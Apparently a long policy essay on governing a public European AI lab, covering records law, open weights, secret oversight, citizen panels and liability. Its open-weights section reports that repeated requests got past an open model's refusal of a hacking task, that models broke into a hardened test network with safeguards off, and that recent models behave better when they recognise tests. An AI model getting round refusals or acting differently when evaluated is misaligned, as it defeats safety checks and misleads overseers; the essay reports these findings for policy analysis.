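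A careful explanation after a closed meeting was enough to raise acceptance. An open process raised it further only when the representatives came close to the ideal of deliberation, listening to one another and arguing on the merits. If seven governments spend an open meeting trading favours over chips, EFAI may gain no more acceptance than it would from a well-written explanation after a closed one.

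In a separate experiment published the same year, de Fine Licht found that openness did less good, and could reduce acceptance, when a decision weighed human life or health against other goods. Releasing a powerful model often involves such a trade-off, because delaying the release may deprive patients of a useful tool, but releasing the model too early may help an attacker.

These results support publishing reasons first, but a lab shouldn't rely on them too heavily. A school decision is familiar and fairly harmless, and participants could judge the explanation from their own experience. Few people can judge a claim about an AI model that way. The experiments also measured perceived legitimacy, and a persuasive explanation can raise acceptance even if it is false. Somebody must therefore be able to compare the published reasons with a record of what people said at the meeting.

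### What the law requires

The main EU law on access to records is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2001). People don't have to give a reason for requesting a document. The institution has 15 working days to release it or explain its refusal. The applicant can then ask the institution to reconsider, which normally takes up to another 15 working days. After that, the applicant can go to court or complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates bad administration in EU bodies.

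The exceptions differ in strength:

- **Security, defence, international relations and economic policy:** The institution must refuse if disclosure would harm one of these interests, however strong the public interest in the document. Privacy has similar protection.
- **Commercial interests, legal advice, investigations and audits:** The institution must refuse unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.
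- **Internal discussions:** The institution may keep these secret only if disclosure would seriously undermine its decision-making, and an overriding public interest again prevails.

An AI lab would probably cite public security most often to justify secrecy, and judges give institutions the most leeway there. A case summary from the civil liberties group Statewatch quotes a ruling that the Council has "wide discretion" to decide whether disclosure could harm public security or the other interests in the first group. A 2013 note for the European Parliament is more encouraging for transparency. It describes the courts as controlling the exceptions tightly and points out that a document is not automatically confidential just because it concerns international relations.

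The regulation also contains several rules worth copying. If only part of a document is sensitive, the institution must release the rest. Exceptions to disclosure can last no more than 30 years, unless they cover commercial interests, privacy or classified documents. Each institution must keep a public register of its documents and report every year how often it refused access, why, and how many sensitive documents it left out of the register. If a lab published these figures, the public could at least see whether it was becoming more secretive.

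The regulation would not automatically cover EFAI, because an EDIC follows its own statutes and its host country's law. A journalist could ask the Commission for any EFAI papers it holds, but not for those that exist only at the lab. The right of access also belongs only to EU citizens and to people and companies based in the EU, so the nurse in Dhaka would depend on goodwill. The founders could use the statutes to apply the regulation to EFAI and extend the right of access to everyone. They should also say whether model weights count as a document, so that a court doesn't have to decide. The regulation's definition covers "any content whatever its medium" about an institution's activities, which leaves unclear whether a file of weights is included.

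#### The Commission President's text messages

A right to see official documents is little use if officials do not keep them. In May 2022 Matina Stevi, a journalist at The New York Times, asked the Commission for the text messages that von der Leyen had exchanged with the chief executive of Pfizer while the EU was buying Covid vaccines. The Commission replied that it held no such documents.

Courts normally presume that an institution is telling the truth when it says it does not hold a document. In *Stevi and NYT v. European Commission* (2025), the General Court held that Stevi had rebutted this presumption with her interview of Pfizer's chief executive, who described exchanging messages with the Commission's President. The Commission therefore had to give a plausible explanation of why it could not find the messages, and it had not done so. At the hearing, it could not even say whether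 anyone had asked the President about them.

The court annulled the refusal and confirmed that institutions must, as far as possible, create and keep records of their activities in a predictable way. It also confirmed that they cannot defeat the right of access by failing to register documents. The point about registration matters because, according to the European Ombudsman, the Commission considers that the regulation covers only registered documents. Verfassungsblog's *Text Messages, Transparency, and the Rule of Law* (2025) still describes the judgment as a missed opportunity to update the reading of an old law.

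Stevi won her case three years after her request, but the messages were gone. The European Ombudsman's *Decision in case 2181/2025/MIG* records that the Commission searched again, this time including the President's phone, and found nothing. The President's head of cabinet had concluded in the summer of 2021 that the messages were "short-lived" and needed no follow-up.

In January 2024, the French president sent European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen a message about a trade agreement. Her phone was set to delete Signal messages automatically, and her office left a request for the message unanswered for 15 months. In her June 2026 *Recommendation on how the European Commission dealt with a request*, the European Ombudsman could not establish whether the message had disappeared before or after the request arrived. She found maladministration and suggested that the Commission preserve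 any document as soon as someone asks for it.

Engineers at an AI lab will settle many questions in chat messages, and keeping every message forever would be expensive and intrusive. The statutes could require a short signed record of every decision to start, continue or release a large model, and forbid disappearing messages about those decisions. Once someone requests records, the lab should keep all related messages until any appeal is over.

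#### CERN's two rules

CERN's convention deals with secrecy more simply, by banning military work and requiring CERN to publish its results. A public AI lab could copy the ban on military work. This would remove one common reason for secrecy, although armies could still use whatever the lab published.

A CERN-style ban would probably also rule out part of CFG's original plan. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues) proposes an open, lower-security tier for most research and a high-security tier for dangerous models and sensitive defensive programmes, which might include intelligence gathering. The founders need to choose between that work and the ban. If they choose the work, a growing part of the lab may become secret under security rules that its first supporters did not expect.

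The publication rule needs an exception for dangerous models. The statutes could require the lab to publish everything except a short list of categories, such as working cyberattacks, and require someone other than the director to approve any addition to the list.

### Should publicly funded models be open-weight?

Supporters of open weights argue that taxpayers should be able to use a model they have paid for, and that outside researchers should be able to examine it without the lab's permission. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), users can also run an open-weight model without sending data to its developer, who cannot later change or withdraw it. A hospital could therefore keep using its model even if EFAI closed.

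The argument from independence is the most convincing. Outside researchers can do much of their work without published weights if the lab gives them deep access on its own computers. The public return is less certain, because anyone can download published weights, and an American company with more chips may profit from them more than a start-up in Tallinn. Publishing may still be a good use of public money, but ministers should not promise voters that the benefits will stay in their own country.

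The objection to publishing a model's weights is that the lab permanently gives up control of the model. AISI points out that the lab can no longer monitor misuse, ban a user or repair a safeguard, and that people who have the weights can often remove the model's training to refuse harmful requests. In AISI's tests, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but repeating the request a few times got around the refusal.

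#### How dangerous are current models?

The most relevant recent evidence is AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network that AISI spent five months building. It has strong defences and, unlike AISI's earlier tests, no deliberate way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

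The models' only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

A real company might have been harder to break into. The simulated network had no human defenders, AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections, and a mistake in the router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But a larger budget or a human guide could have made the models more effective. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk. OpenAI uses that rating for models that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

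AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer can do with the models. But this is the right test for deciding whether to publish weights, since a criminal who has the weights can try to remove the safeguards too. A public lab that built a model this capable should not publish its weights in 2026.

Withholding a model's weights mostly delays when similar abilities become openly available. In July, AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026. If the gap stayed the same, an open-weight model with similar abilities would appear between March and June 2027, about when EFAI is due to open. AISI warns that its findings do not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in ability.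 Even a few months' delay would let hospitals and power companies use the closed models to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

Juijn and colleagues planned for this uncertainty. Their proposed lab would build on open models if private developers kept releasing them at the frontier, and train closed models in its high-security tier if open ones became too dangerous. It could also combine the two approaches. In 2024, they thought existing models were probably safe to leave open. That judgement was reasonable then, and it shows why a lab should review its policy every six months or so instead of committing to openness or secrecy in its founding treaty.

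Keeping a model's weights secret also protects nobody if they are stolen. Juijn and colleagues use a five-level security scale from the American think tank RAND. They want the weights protected at level 3 from the start, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. They would leave level 5 for later, although only that level might stop the most determined operations of the strongest states. Until then, a lab could deny its own citizens a model that a foreign intelligence service already has.

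#### Staged access

Under staged access, each wider release of a model needs its own approval. This lets a lab share a dangerous model gradually and publish the weights last, if at all. The lab can learn from each stage before moving to the next, provided someone watches for misuse and has the power to stop the rollout.

OpenAI tried a version of this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that it feared people would use to produce fake news. It released four sizes of the model between February and November, and published the largest after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had built their own version of the largest model. GPT-2 proved fairly harmless, so the delay did little harm, but the episode shows how soon others can make withholding a model pointless by building their own.

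Sharing weights with selected researchers is much riskier than letting them use the model remotely. Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model this way in February 2023, and within about two weeks somebody had put them on the public internet. A lab should treat any wide distribution of weights to researchers as publication.

Member governments might still want copies of the lab's models on their own computers, so that nobody could cut them off. If seven sites each had an independent 1 per cent chance of theft a year, the annual chance of at least one theft would be about 7 per cent. Two or three well-protected copies would give governments most of the same independence with less than half the risk of theft.

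Another option is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the finished model is safer to publish. AISI found that this filtering worked for open-weight biology models, but that further training could sometimes undo it. Filtering is therefore useful for models of moderate risk, but too fragile to justify publishing a model that could help somebody start an epidemic.

### Overseeing what stays secret

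Parliaments usually oversee secret work through a small committee whose members may see classified material. EFAI's seven parliaments could each appoint two or three members to a joint committee that has its own engineers and the right to question the director. Auditors would need the same clearance to check spending on secret projects.

Such committees can know about a problem and still be unable to act. In July 2003 the American government briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate's intelligence committee, about a secret surveillance programme. He wrote to the vice-president that day to express his concern, explaining that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and that the secrecy rules prevented him from consulting anyone who was. He kept a sealed copy of the letter, and the public learned of the programme from a newspaper more than two years later.

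The few people with clearance may also come to share the outlook of those they oversee. They depend on the lab for information, meet its managers regularly and may enjoy knowing what their colleagues don't. Security services can make this worse if they decide who gets clearance and turn down awkward candidates. Opposition parties should therefore hold at least half the committee's seats, members should serve a single term, and an independent judge should hear appeals against refused clearances. The committee also needs a way to warn the public. In Germany, the panel that oversees the intelligence services can publish an assessment of a particular affair if two-thirds of the members present agree, and members who disagree can publish their own view.

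International projects add another obstacle, because governments often share secrets on condition that the recipient doesn't pass them on without permission. When a committee of the Bundestag investigated American surveillance, the German government refused to give it a list of search terms that had come from the United States. Germany's constitutional court upheld the refusal in 2016. At EFAI, a similar rule could let any one government keep documents from the other six parliaments. The statutes should give the joint committee access to information the lab creates or receives for its own projects, whatever its origin.

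Inspectors can go further than a committee, because they visit the site and examine the machines. But they may see only what the lab declares. In the 1980s, international nuclear inspectors regularly visited declared facilities at Tuwaitha in Iraq, while the government ran a secret weapons programme partly in other buildings at the same site. An AI lab's inspectors should be able to arrive unannounced and compare the electricity and computing time the lab used with the projects it reported. A large gap would suggest an undeclared training run, although a lab could still hide one by renting computers elsewhere.

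Redacted reports give the public some information while the full versions stay secret, but they work badly when the body being criticized decides what to redact. The US Senate's intelligence committee approved its report on the CIA's treatment of prisoners in December 2012 and published a summary two years later, after long arguments over redactions. At a public lab, redactions should expire after 12 months unless the safety authority renews them and publishes a reason. The joint committee should be able to challenge renewals, because the authority might renew everything out of caution. Some information should stay secret much longer, such as instructions for making a pathogen, which remain dangerous even after the model that wrote them is outdated.

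#### Checking claims without revealing data

Some technical methods let outsiders check a claim without seeing the data behind it. The simplest uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character produces a different fingerprint, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from its fingerprint. The lab could publish the fingerprint of a secret test report on the day the testers finished it. If the lab released the report two years later, anyone could recompute the fingerprint and confirm that nobody had changed the text.

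If the secret is very short, such as "pass" or "fail", an outsider could compute the fingerprint of both words and see which one matches. The lab can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before fingerprinting it. But the method proves only that the report is unchanged, not that it is true.

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a calculation gave a certain result, without revealing anything else about the private data used in it. A lab could use one to prove that the model with a given fingerprint achieved a given test score, without revealing the weights. Producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model, so the method is still impractical for the largest models. Rost warns that recent models recognise tests and behave better than usual during them, so a correctly proven score could still be misleading.

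Secure hardware is cheaper. The lab loads the weights into a sealed part of a chip, and an outside evaluator loads the test into the same part. The chip runs the test and signs the result, and neither side sees what the other loaded. But researchers have repeatedly found flaws in such chips, and everyone has to trust the manufacturer. AMD, which is helping to fund EFAI, makes processors with this feature, so the lab should repeat its most important checks on another company's hardware.

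## Giving citizens a say

Citizens can help write the rules a lab applies to its secrets, models and money, even if few of them will read its secret test reports. Governments and AI companies have tried several ways of consulting the public. Participants have produced sensible recommendations, but the people in power have seldom had to act on them.

### Which decisions citizens can help with

Citizens can contribute most when a decision depends on values:

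- **Aims:** Engineers can estimate what a medical model or a climate model would cost, but they have no special knowledge of which one matters more.
- **Behaviour of models:** People who use a benefits office can say whether its chatbot should discuss politics, or when it should pass them to a human.
- **Acceptable risk:** Citizens can say how long they would wait for a useful medical model if waiting made an attack on a hospital less likely.
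- **Who benefits:** They can judge whether start-ups should pay for computing time, or whether poorer countries should get a model free.

Some decisions are poorly suited to citizen deliberation. Testers may need weeks and secret data to find out whether a model can break into a network. A lab that has to warn governments within 24 hours of an incident can't wait for a discussion that takes months. And a company that loses a contract, or a manager who loses a job, should get a decision under fixed rules from somebody they can challenge.

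Setting safety thresholds requires both citizens and experts. Citizens could decide that the lab must not publish any model that gives an untrained criminal a realistic chance of shutting down a hospital. Expert testers would then determine which models do so. If the lab instead asked citizens to set the threshold as a number of arithmetic operations used in training, they would probably repeat the figure the last expert had given them.

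### A panel chosen by lot

In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lot hear evidence, discuss it in small groups and write recommendations. The European Commission calls its version a citizens' panel, and a lab that already has an assembly of member governments could use that name to avoid confusing the two.

Each European Citizens' Panel has about 150 members from all 27 EU countries. For a 2025 panel on fairness between generations, recruiters knocked on doors in 150 randomly chosen places, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Treating all generations fairly*. A second draw picked the members from those who were interested, balancing gender, education, occupation, and urban or rural residence. A panel usually meets for three weekends. Members suggest ideas at the first, draft recommendations at the second and finish them at the third, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission completes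 long term EU budget with Citizens’ Panel recommendations* (2025). Interpreters let members speak their own language, and for a panel on hatred in society the European Commission streamed the plenary sessions in all EU languages.

The panel most relevant to a public lab met between March and May 2025 to discuss the EU's 2028–2034 budget, which is due to provide most of the public funding for the AI gigafactories. It made 23 recommendations, and the Commission attached them to its budget proposal that July, according to Mehr Demokratie's *23 recommendations on the EU budget*. In *Citizens help shape the EU's long-term budget*, the Commission claims that the panel's ideas "profoundly shaped" the proposal.

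That is hard to believe without more evidence. The Commission had already promised a simpler, more flexible budget in February 2025, six weeks before the panel first met, and it published the full proposal two months after the panel finished. Some recommendations, such as simplifying administrative procedures, matched what officials already wanted. The panel may have changed some details, but nobody has shown that it changed a major decision.

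An earlier panel made 13 recommendations on energy efficiency in 2024. Missions Publiques' *When Citizens' Recommendations Influence European Policies* reports that the Commission acted on them. Missions Publiques organises citizen participation for a living, so its assessment is not independent. But in February 2026 the Commission invited members of both panels back to explain to them what it had done with their work, and a lab should do the same.

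#### The Global Assembly

In 2021, civil society groups organised the first citizens' assembly with members from all over the world, the Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis. A computer picked 100 points on the world map, weighted by population, in 49 countries. A local organisation near each point then recruited four to six candidates, and a second lottery chose one of them. Members spent 68 hours over 11 weeks in online meetings, hearing experts and writing a declaration for COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023, *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*).

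About 70 of the assembly's 100 members lived on ten US dollars a day or less, according to Democracy International's *Global Assembly*, and the organisers paid everyone for taking part. The project had nearly $1 million in funding (e-mc2.gr, *Global citizens’ assembly to be chosen for UN climate talks*, 2021), or roughly $10,000 per member, though some of that paid for other activities.

The assembly included people who are usually ignored in international politics, but the lottery was not fully random. Some local organisers recruited friends or colleagues, partly because of the pandemic and partly because approaching strangers was dangerous in some cities. English was the shared language, and the quality of translation varied. Experts mostly spoke in recorded videos, so members could not easily question them, and some members came to see the assembly as a class taught by the facilitators.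 Curato and colleagues also found that members discussed a narrower range of views than the wider public does, with no climate denial and little criticism of economic growth.

This last problem could easily recur at an AI lab. If the lab's managers choose the experts, a panel may never hear a good argument against building the model at all. An outside committee that includes at least one serious critic of the lab should choose the experts instead.

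The assembly changed no decision at the conference. *Analysing the Global Assembly's influence* (Conway-Lamb, Chalaye and colleagues, 2025) found that neither the conference nor any government formally endorsed the assembly's recommendations. The organisers had kept their distance from governments to protect the assembly's independence, so no institution had promised to act. They also announced the declaration on the conference's first day, long after governments had settled most of their positions. About 70 per cent of members had expected the assembly to make a considerable difference, but little more than half still did afterwards.

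A second global assembly, on food and climate, met online between January and March 2026. Its 105 members came from 60 countries and territories and agreed on 22 proposals after 42 hours of discussion, according to Global Assembly's *22 Calls to Action*. It is too early to judge the proposals' effect.

### Drawing 150 people from seven countries

Suppose EFAI wants a panel of 150 people from its seven founding countries, which have about 272 million inhabitants. Germany has more than 120 times as many people as Luxembourg, so the rule for dividing the seats matters a great deal.

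Under proportional allocation, each country's share of the seats equals its share of the population, so one seat represents about 1.8 million people. Luxembourg, with 680,000 people, is entitled to 0.38 of a seat, which rounds to zero. A second rule guarantees every country at least ten seats and divides the rest by population. A third allocates seats in proportion to the square root of each country's population. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield, 2026) considers this compromise for international surveys.

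| Country | Population (millions) | Proportional | Minimum of ten | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 83.5 | 46 | 40 | 36 |
| France | 68.6 | 38 | 33 | 32 |
| Italy | 58.9 | 33 | 29 | 30 |
| Poland | 36.5 | 20 | 18 | 23 |
| Netherlands | 18.0 | 10 | 10 | 17 |
| Finland | 5.6 | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| Luxembourg | 0.7 | 0 | 10 | 3 |

The minimum helps Finland as well as Luxembourg, because three people cannot reflect a country's variety. If a group makes up a fifth of Finns, a random draw of three people will miss it about half the time, while a draw of ten will miss it about one time in nine.

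A minimum of ten seats per country makes representation unequal. A resident of Luxembourg is about 30 times as likely to get a seat as a resident of Germany. The three smallest countries have 9 per cent of the people but 20 per cent of the seats, which could decide a close vote. The organisers can correct for this by publishing each result twice, once as a simple count and once with each member's vote weighted by the population they represent. If the two results differ, readers will know that the outcome depends on how much weight small countries are given.

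Weighting makes the result somewhat less precise, because it depends more heavily on fewer people. By Hadfield's formula, the weighted panel would be about as precise as 135 people drawn in exact proportion. Losing the equivalent of 15 people seems acceptable in order to include Luxembourg and hear from more than three Finns. The minimum of ten is therefore the best of the three rules for EFAI, but it would not work for a lab with 40 members, where the guaranteed seats alone would exceed 150.

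None of these rules gives a seat to people outside the founding countries, though a dangerous release could harm them too. A lottery can include such people, as the Global Assembly did when two of its 100 members came from Bangladesh. EFAI could add 20 members from non-member countries whenever a panel discusses risk, but not when it discusses the budget.

### Online deliberation with a thousand people

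Online deliberation is cheaper and reaches more people, but each participant spends much less time on the issue. On Remesh, a commercial platform, participants type answers to a moderator's question, then vote on whether they agree with other people's answers and choose between pairs of them. After about ten questions, which take between 15 minutes and an hour, the organisers can see which statements have wide support. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) reports that the UN has run more than 60 such dialogues, including one during ceasefire talks in Libya.

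#### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, uses this method for its Global Dialogues on AI. According to CIP's *Global Dialogues*, a survey company recruits about 1,000 people for each round, and partners such as AI companies and governments can add questions. The rounds continued in 2026. In one, CIP asked 1,041 people in 64 countries how to share the wealth AI creates, and in another it asked 1,103 people in 69 countries about AI and democracy.

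CIP describes the dialogues as the world's most representative source on what people want from AI. Hadfield, who works with CIP, gives a less favourable assessment. He compared the mix of country, sex and age among 7,522 participants in seven rounds with that of the world's population. The two overlapped by 34 per cent on average, while a perfectly chosen sample of 1,000 could have reached 79 per cent. After weighting to correct for this, an average round was about as precise as a random sample of 189 people, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points instead of three. Rural people were especially underrepresented, as one would expect in an online survey.

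Published results from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) also need careful reading. CIP's *Democracy and AI* (2025) reports that 58 per cent of people thought AI could make better decisions for them than their local elected representatives. A month later, *How the World Lives with AI* reported 37 per cent for nearly the same question, and said that 58 per cent trust chatbots more than elected representatives. The questions may have differed slightly, but a minister who quoted the wrong figure could badly mislead a parliament.

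CIP reports that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used its findings to test assumptions and plan evaluations. It does not name any decision that they changed as a result. Its most useful idea for a lab is the "committed audience", an organisation that promises before a dialogue begins to take the results into account.

#### Rules for a chatbot

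People can also help write the rules a model learns from. In 2023, Anthropic and CIP asked 1,002 American adults how a chatbot should behave (Huang, Liao et al., *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). Participants were broadly typical in age, gender, income and region, but the researchers excluded anyone who had never heard of generative AI. Each person voted on at least 30 statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", before adding their own. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

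The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and impossible requests, which left 275 statements. Software then sorted participants into two groups according to their opinions. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other that did. A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to be included. If one group was twice the size of the other, a statement backed by 90 per cent of the larger group and 50 per cent of the smaller would have had the support of 77 per cent of all participants, but it would have failed with a score of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

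*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) warns that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects a large minority that votes as a group, but it does little for a small one. If deaf people made up 1 per cent of participants, the software would almost certainly not treat them as a separate group.

Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on principles it had written itself. About half of the ideas in the two sets overlapped, but the public put more weight on impartiality and on access for disabled people. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than the other in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well in language and mathematics. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether the model followed its principles, and they left it to resolve conflicts between those principles.

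The experiment changed a product slightly. In March 2024 Anthropic added a principle on respect for disability rights to the rules for its Claude models and credited this research. But the company chose which idea to adopt, and participants had no way to insist on the others.

OpenAI tried something similar in 2025 with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English. Participants ranked possible answers to sensitive questions, and the company compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The rankings matched the Model Spec about 80 per cent of the time. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the company adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest after an internal review. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the new wording reflected what they had meant. A lab could fix this at little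 expense by letting participants vote on the final text.

### Open consultation and seats for civil society

In an open consultation, the lab publishes a draft and some questions, and anyone may reply. Staff then summarise the replies and explain what they changed. Consultations are good for finding mistakes, because a hospital engineer or a lawyer may notice something that 150 randomly chosen people would miss, but they are a poor way to measure opinion. When the European Commission asked in 2018 whether to stop changing the clocks, it received 4.6 million replies, about 70 per cent of them from Germany. Within weeks, the Commission proposed ending the clock changes, but member states still had not agreed by the end of 2025.

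Consultations don't have to favour rich countries. In written consultations for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, more than half of the suggestions came from Asia and Africa, according to Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Civil society groups sent more suggestions than any other kind of participant. These groups know a lot, but they speak for their members and causes, so some campaigners want a separate track for ordinary citizens in the UN talks (Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026)).

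A seat on the board gives civil society more lasting influence. The Global Fund, which pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, has 20 voting board members in two groups of ten, and a decision needs two-thirds of each group. Three of the ten seats in one group belong to non-profits and to communities affected by the diseases. Those three members can block a decision only if a government in their group joins them.

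An EDIC could give civil society a few votes as long as its member states kept the majority. Patients' groups, trade unions and digital rights organisations could each nominate candidates. These groups should choose the representatives themselves so that governments cannot pick the candidates most sympathetic to them. The representatives would need paid staff, since a volunteer cannot read hundreds of pages before each meeting. They should also disclose any money they receive from the lab's funders.

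The table shows how EFAI might use each method, with rough cost estimates. The estimate for the panel is based on France's climate convention of 2019–2020, which cost about €5.4 million for 150 people over seven weekends.

| | Citizens' panel | Online deliberation | Open consultation | Civil-society seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Lottery, balanced by age, gender, education and region | Survey company, with quotas | Anyone who replies | Nomination by outside groups |
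| Numbers | 150 | 1,000 or more | No limit | Two or three |
| Languages | Interpreters for six | Machine translation that speakers check | Documents in six | The board's working language |
| Length | Three weekends | Up to an hour a round | 12 weeks | One term of three or four years |
| Cost | €2–3 million | €50,000–100,000 a round | €100,000–200,000 | €100,000 a seat each year |
| Result | Recommendations that governments must answer | Statements ranked by support | Published summary and reply | A vote, or a right to speak |

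The methods work well in sequence. An open consultation could collect options, an online round could identify the ones that divide people, and the panel could spend its weekends discussing those. One panel a year would take less than 1 per cent of EFAI's annual resources, if EFAI's computing time is valued at €2 an hour.

### Should everyone else defer to a panel?

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues against letting a panel of citizens decide, even if it is well informed and fairly chosen. Suppose 150 people spend three weekends learning about AI and conclude that EFAI should publish a powerful model. They started out as a fair sample of the public, but what they learned changed their minds, so they no longer think as the public does. The voter in Kraków, who was not there, has no particular reason to believe that she would have reached the same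 conclusion, and she might well have sided with the panel's minority. She also cannot vote the panel's members out.

Lafont calls it blind deference when voters must accept a panel's decision without any control over the people who made it. She thinks a democracy has to persuade its citizens and cannot bypass them. Panels can help by showing what people might think if they knew more, or by giving citizens arguments to challenge their government.

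Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, defends panels with real power in *Open Democracy* (2020). She points out that people are also asked to defer to elected parliaments. Few voters follow a bill on AI, and most chose their representative for other reasons. Elections also favour people with money, confidence and connections, while a lottery gives everyone an equal chance to serve. People need not defer blindly if a panel works in public, takes suggestions from outsiders and gives its reasons. Citizens could authorise such panels by majority vote and demand a referendum when they disagreed with a panel.

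Landemore is right that voters have less control over parliaments than Lafont's argument suggests. But an equal chance of being selected is not worth much when it is tiny. Under proportional allocation, a resident of EFAI's countries would have about a one in 1.8 million chance of joining a given panel, and about a one in 36,000 chance of joining any of 50 panels.

The referendum is her better safeguard. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion, and a year later 66 per cent of voters approved the necessary constitutional change. Lafont could accept this process too, because the assembly informed the debate and the voters then decided for themselves. However, there is no procedure for holding a referendum on an AI lab in seven countries.

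A panel should therefore advise EFAI, not make its decisions. It could still have one modest power, to make the member governments debate a decision again and hold a second vote in public. Nobody would have to defer to the panel, because elected governments would still make the final decision.

### Participation as cover

A panel that only advises can end up with no influence over decisions. Sherry Arnstein, an American policy analyst, warned in 1969 that consultation without power lets officials claim they considered everyone while they carry on as before. A lab could ask citizens how polite its chatbot should be, publicize the consultation, and still decide alone whether to train a model that can attack power stations.

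Even a clear promise may not stop a government from setting aside citizens' proposals. President Macron said he would pass on the proposals of France's climate convention "without filter", to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. His government later rejected some and weakened others. In February 2021 the convention's members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work.

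A better remedy is to require politicians by law to respond to citizens' recommendations. Since 2019, the parliament of Belgium's German-speaking community has had a permanent council of citizens chosen by lot, which picks subjects for larger citizens' panels. The parliament must discuss each panel's recommendations with the panel's members and publicly give reasons if it rejects any.

EFAI's statutes could adopt this duty with a few additions. Before recruiting a panel, the lab would publish which options were still open, so that members would not spend three weekends on a settled question. Within 90 days of receiving the panel's recommendations, the governments would accept, change or refuse each one in writing, with reasons. For anything they accepted, they would name who would carry it out and by when. The panel would meet again after a year and publish its own judgement of what had happened.

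The lab should also take no irreversible step on the subject until the governments have replied. If it published a model's weights while the panel was still discussing whether to release them, the panel's answer would come too late.

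## Handling complaints, harm and liability

Suppose a criminal downloads an open-weight model from a European lab and uses it to shut down the computers of a hospital in Dhaka. A patient dies, a nurse loses two months' pay, and the police never find the attacker. The nurse and the patient's family want compensation, and they want to know why the lab released the model. Their options depend on the lab's legal form:

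- **Treaty organisation:** Courts in the member states would normally dismiss the claim because the lab has immunity. Bangladesh never signed the treaty, so a court in Dhaka might hear the case, but the lab probably owns nothing there, and European courts would be unlikely to enforce the judgment. That leaves the lab's own complaints procedure, if it has one, and Bangladesh's diplomats.
- **Joint undertaking:** The family could claim damages in the EU's courts in Luxembourg. They would have to show that the lab seriously broke the law and that this directly caused the harm.
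- **National non-profit:** The family could sue in the lab's home country like anyone else. Under EU rules, the court would usually apply the law of the country where the damage occurred, in this case Bangladesh.

EFAI would be closest to the non-profit, because outsiders can generally sue an EDIC in its host country's courts. But if the family won a large sum, the lab might be unable to pay, since an EDIC's members are normally liable only up to their contributions.

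Whatever the lab's legal form, the family would struggle to prove which model the criminal used, because he ran it on his own computer and the lab has no record of the attack. New EU rules on defective products cover software put on the market after 9 December 2026. But they exempt free open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity, so a non-profit that publishes weights for free may not be liable under them.

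### Why international organisations have immunity

Immunity stops a national court from hearing a case, however good the claim. Without it, a judge in the host country could freeze the lab's bank account or order the lab to hand over another member's secrets. The leading European case on the limits of immunity is *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999).

Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy, two British programmers, had worked at ESA's operations centre in Darmstadt since 1977, always under contracts with outside firms. When their contracts ended in 1990, they sued ESA, arguing that a German law on temporary workers had made them its employees. ESA claimed immunity, which its Council refused to waive, and the German courts dismissed the case.

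The two men then complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Germany had denied them access to a court, but the judges unanimously disagreed. They accepted that immunity protects international organisations from interference by individual governments, but said states could not escape their human rights duties by creating an organisation. An important factor was whether the men had "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights. The judges thought they did, because the men could have gone to ESA's independent Appeals Board or sued the firms that had hired them out.

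The ruling gives founders a good reason to provide an alternative to national courts, but the test is fairly weak. The Appeals Board heard only staff disputes, and it would first have had to decide whether the two contractors counted as staff. In 2013 the same court upheld the UN's immunity against relatives of people murdered at Srebrenica, even though the relatives had no alternative to the national courts.

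ESA's rules are of little use to outsiders such as the nurse. Its Council must waive immunity when immunity would impede justice, but only if the Council itself decides that a waiver would not harm ESA's interests. A member state can take a dispute over damage to arbitration, but if the lab had a similar treaty, Bangladesh could not do so unless it joined.

### A lender in Washington and a power plant in India

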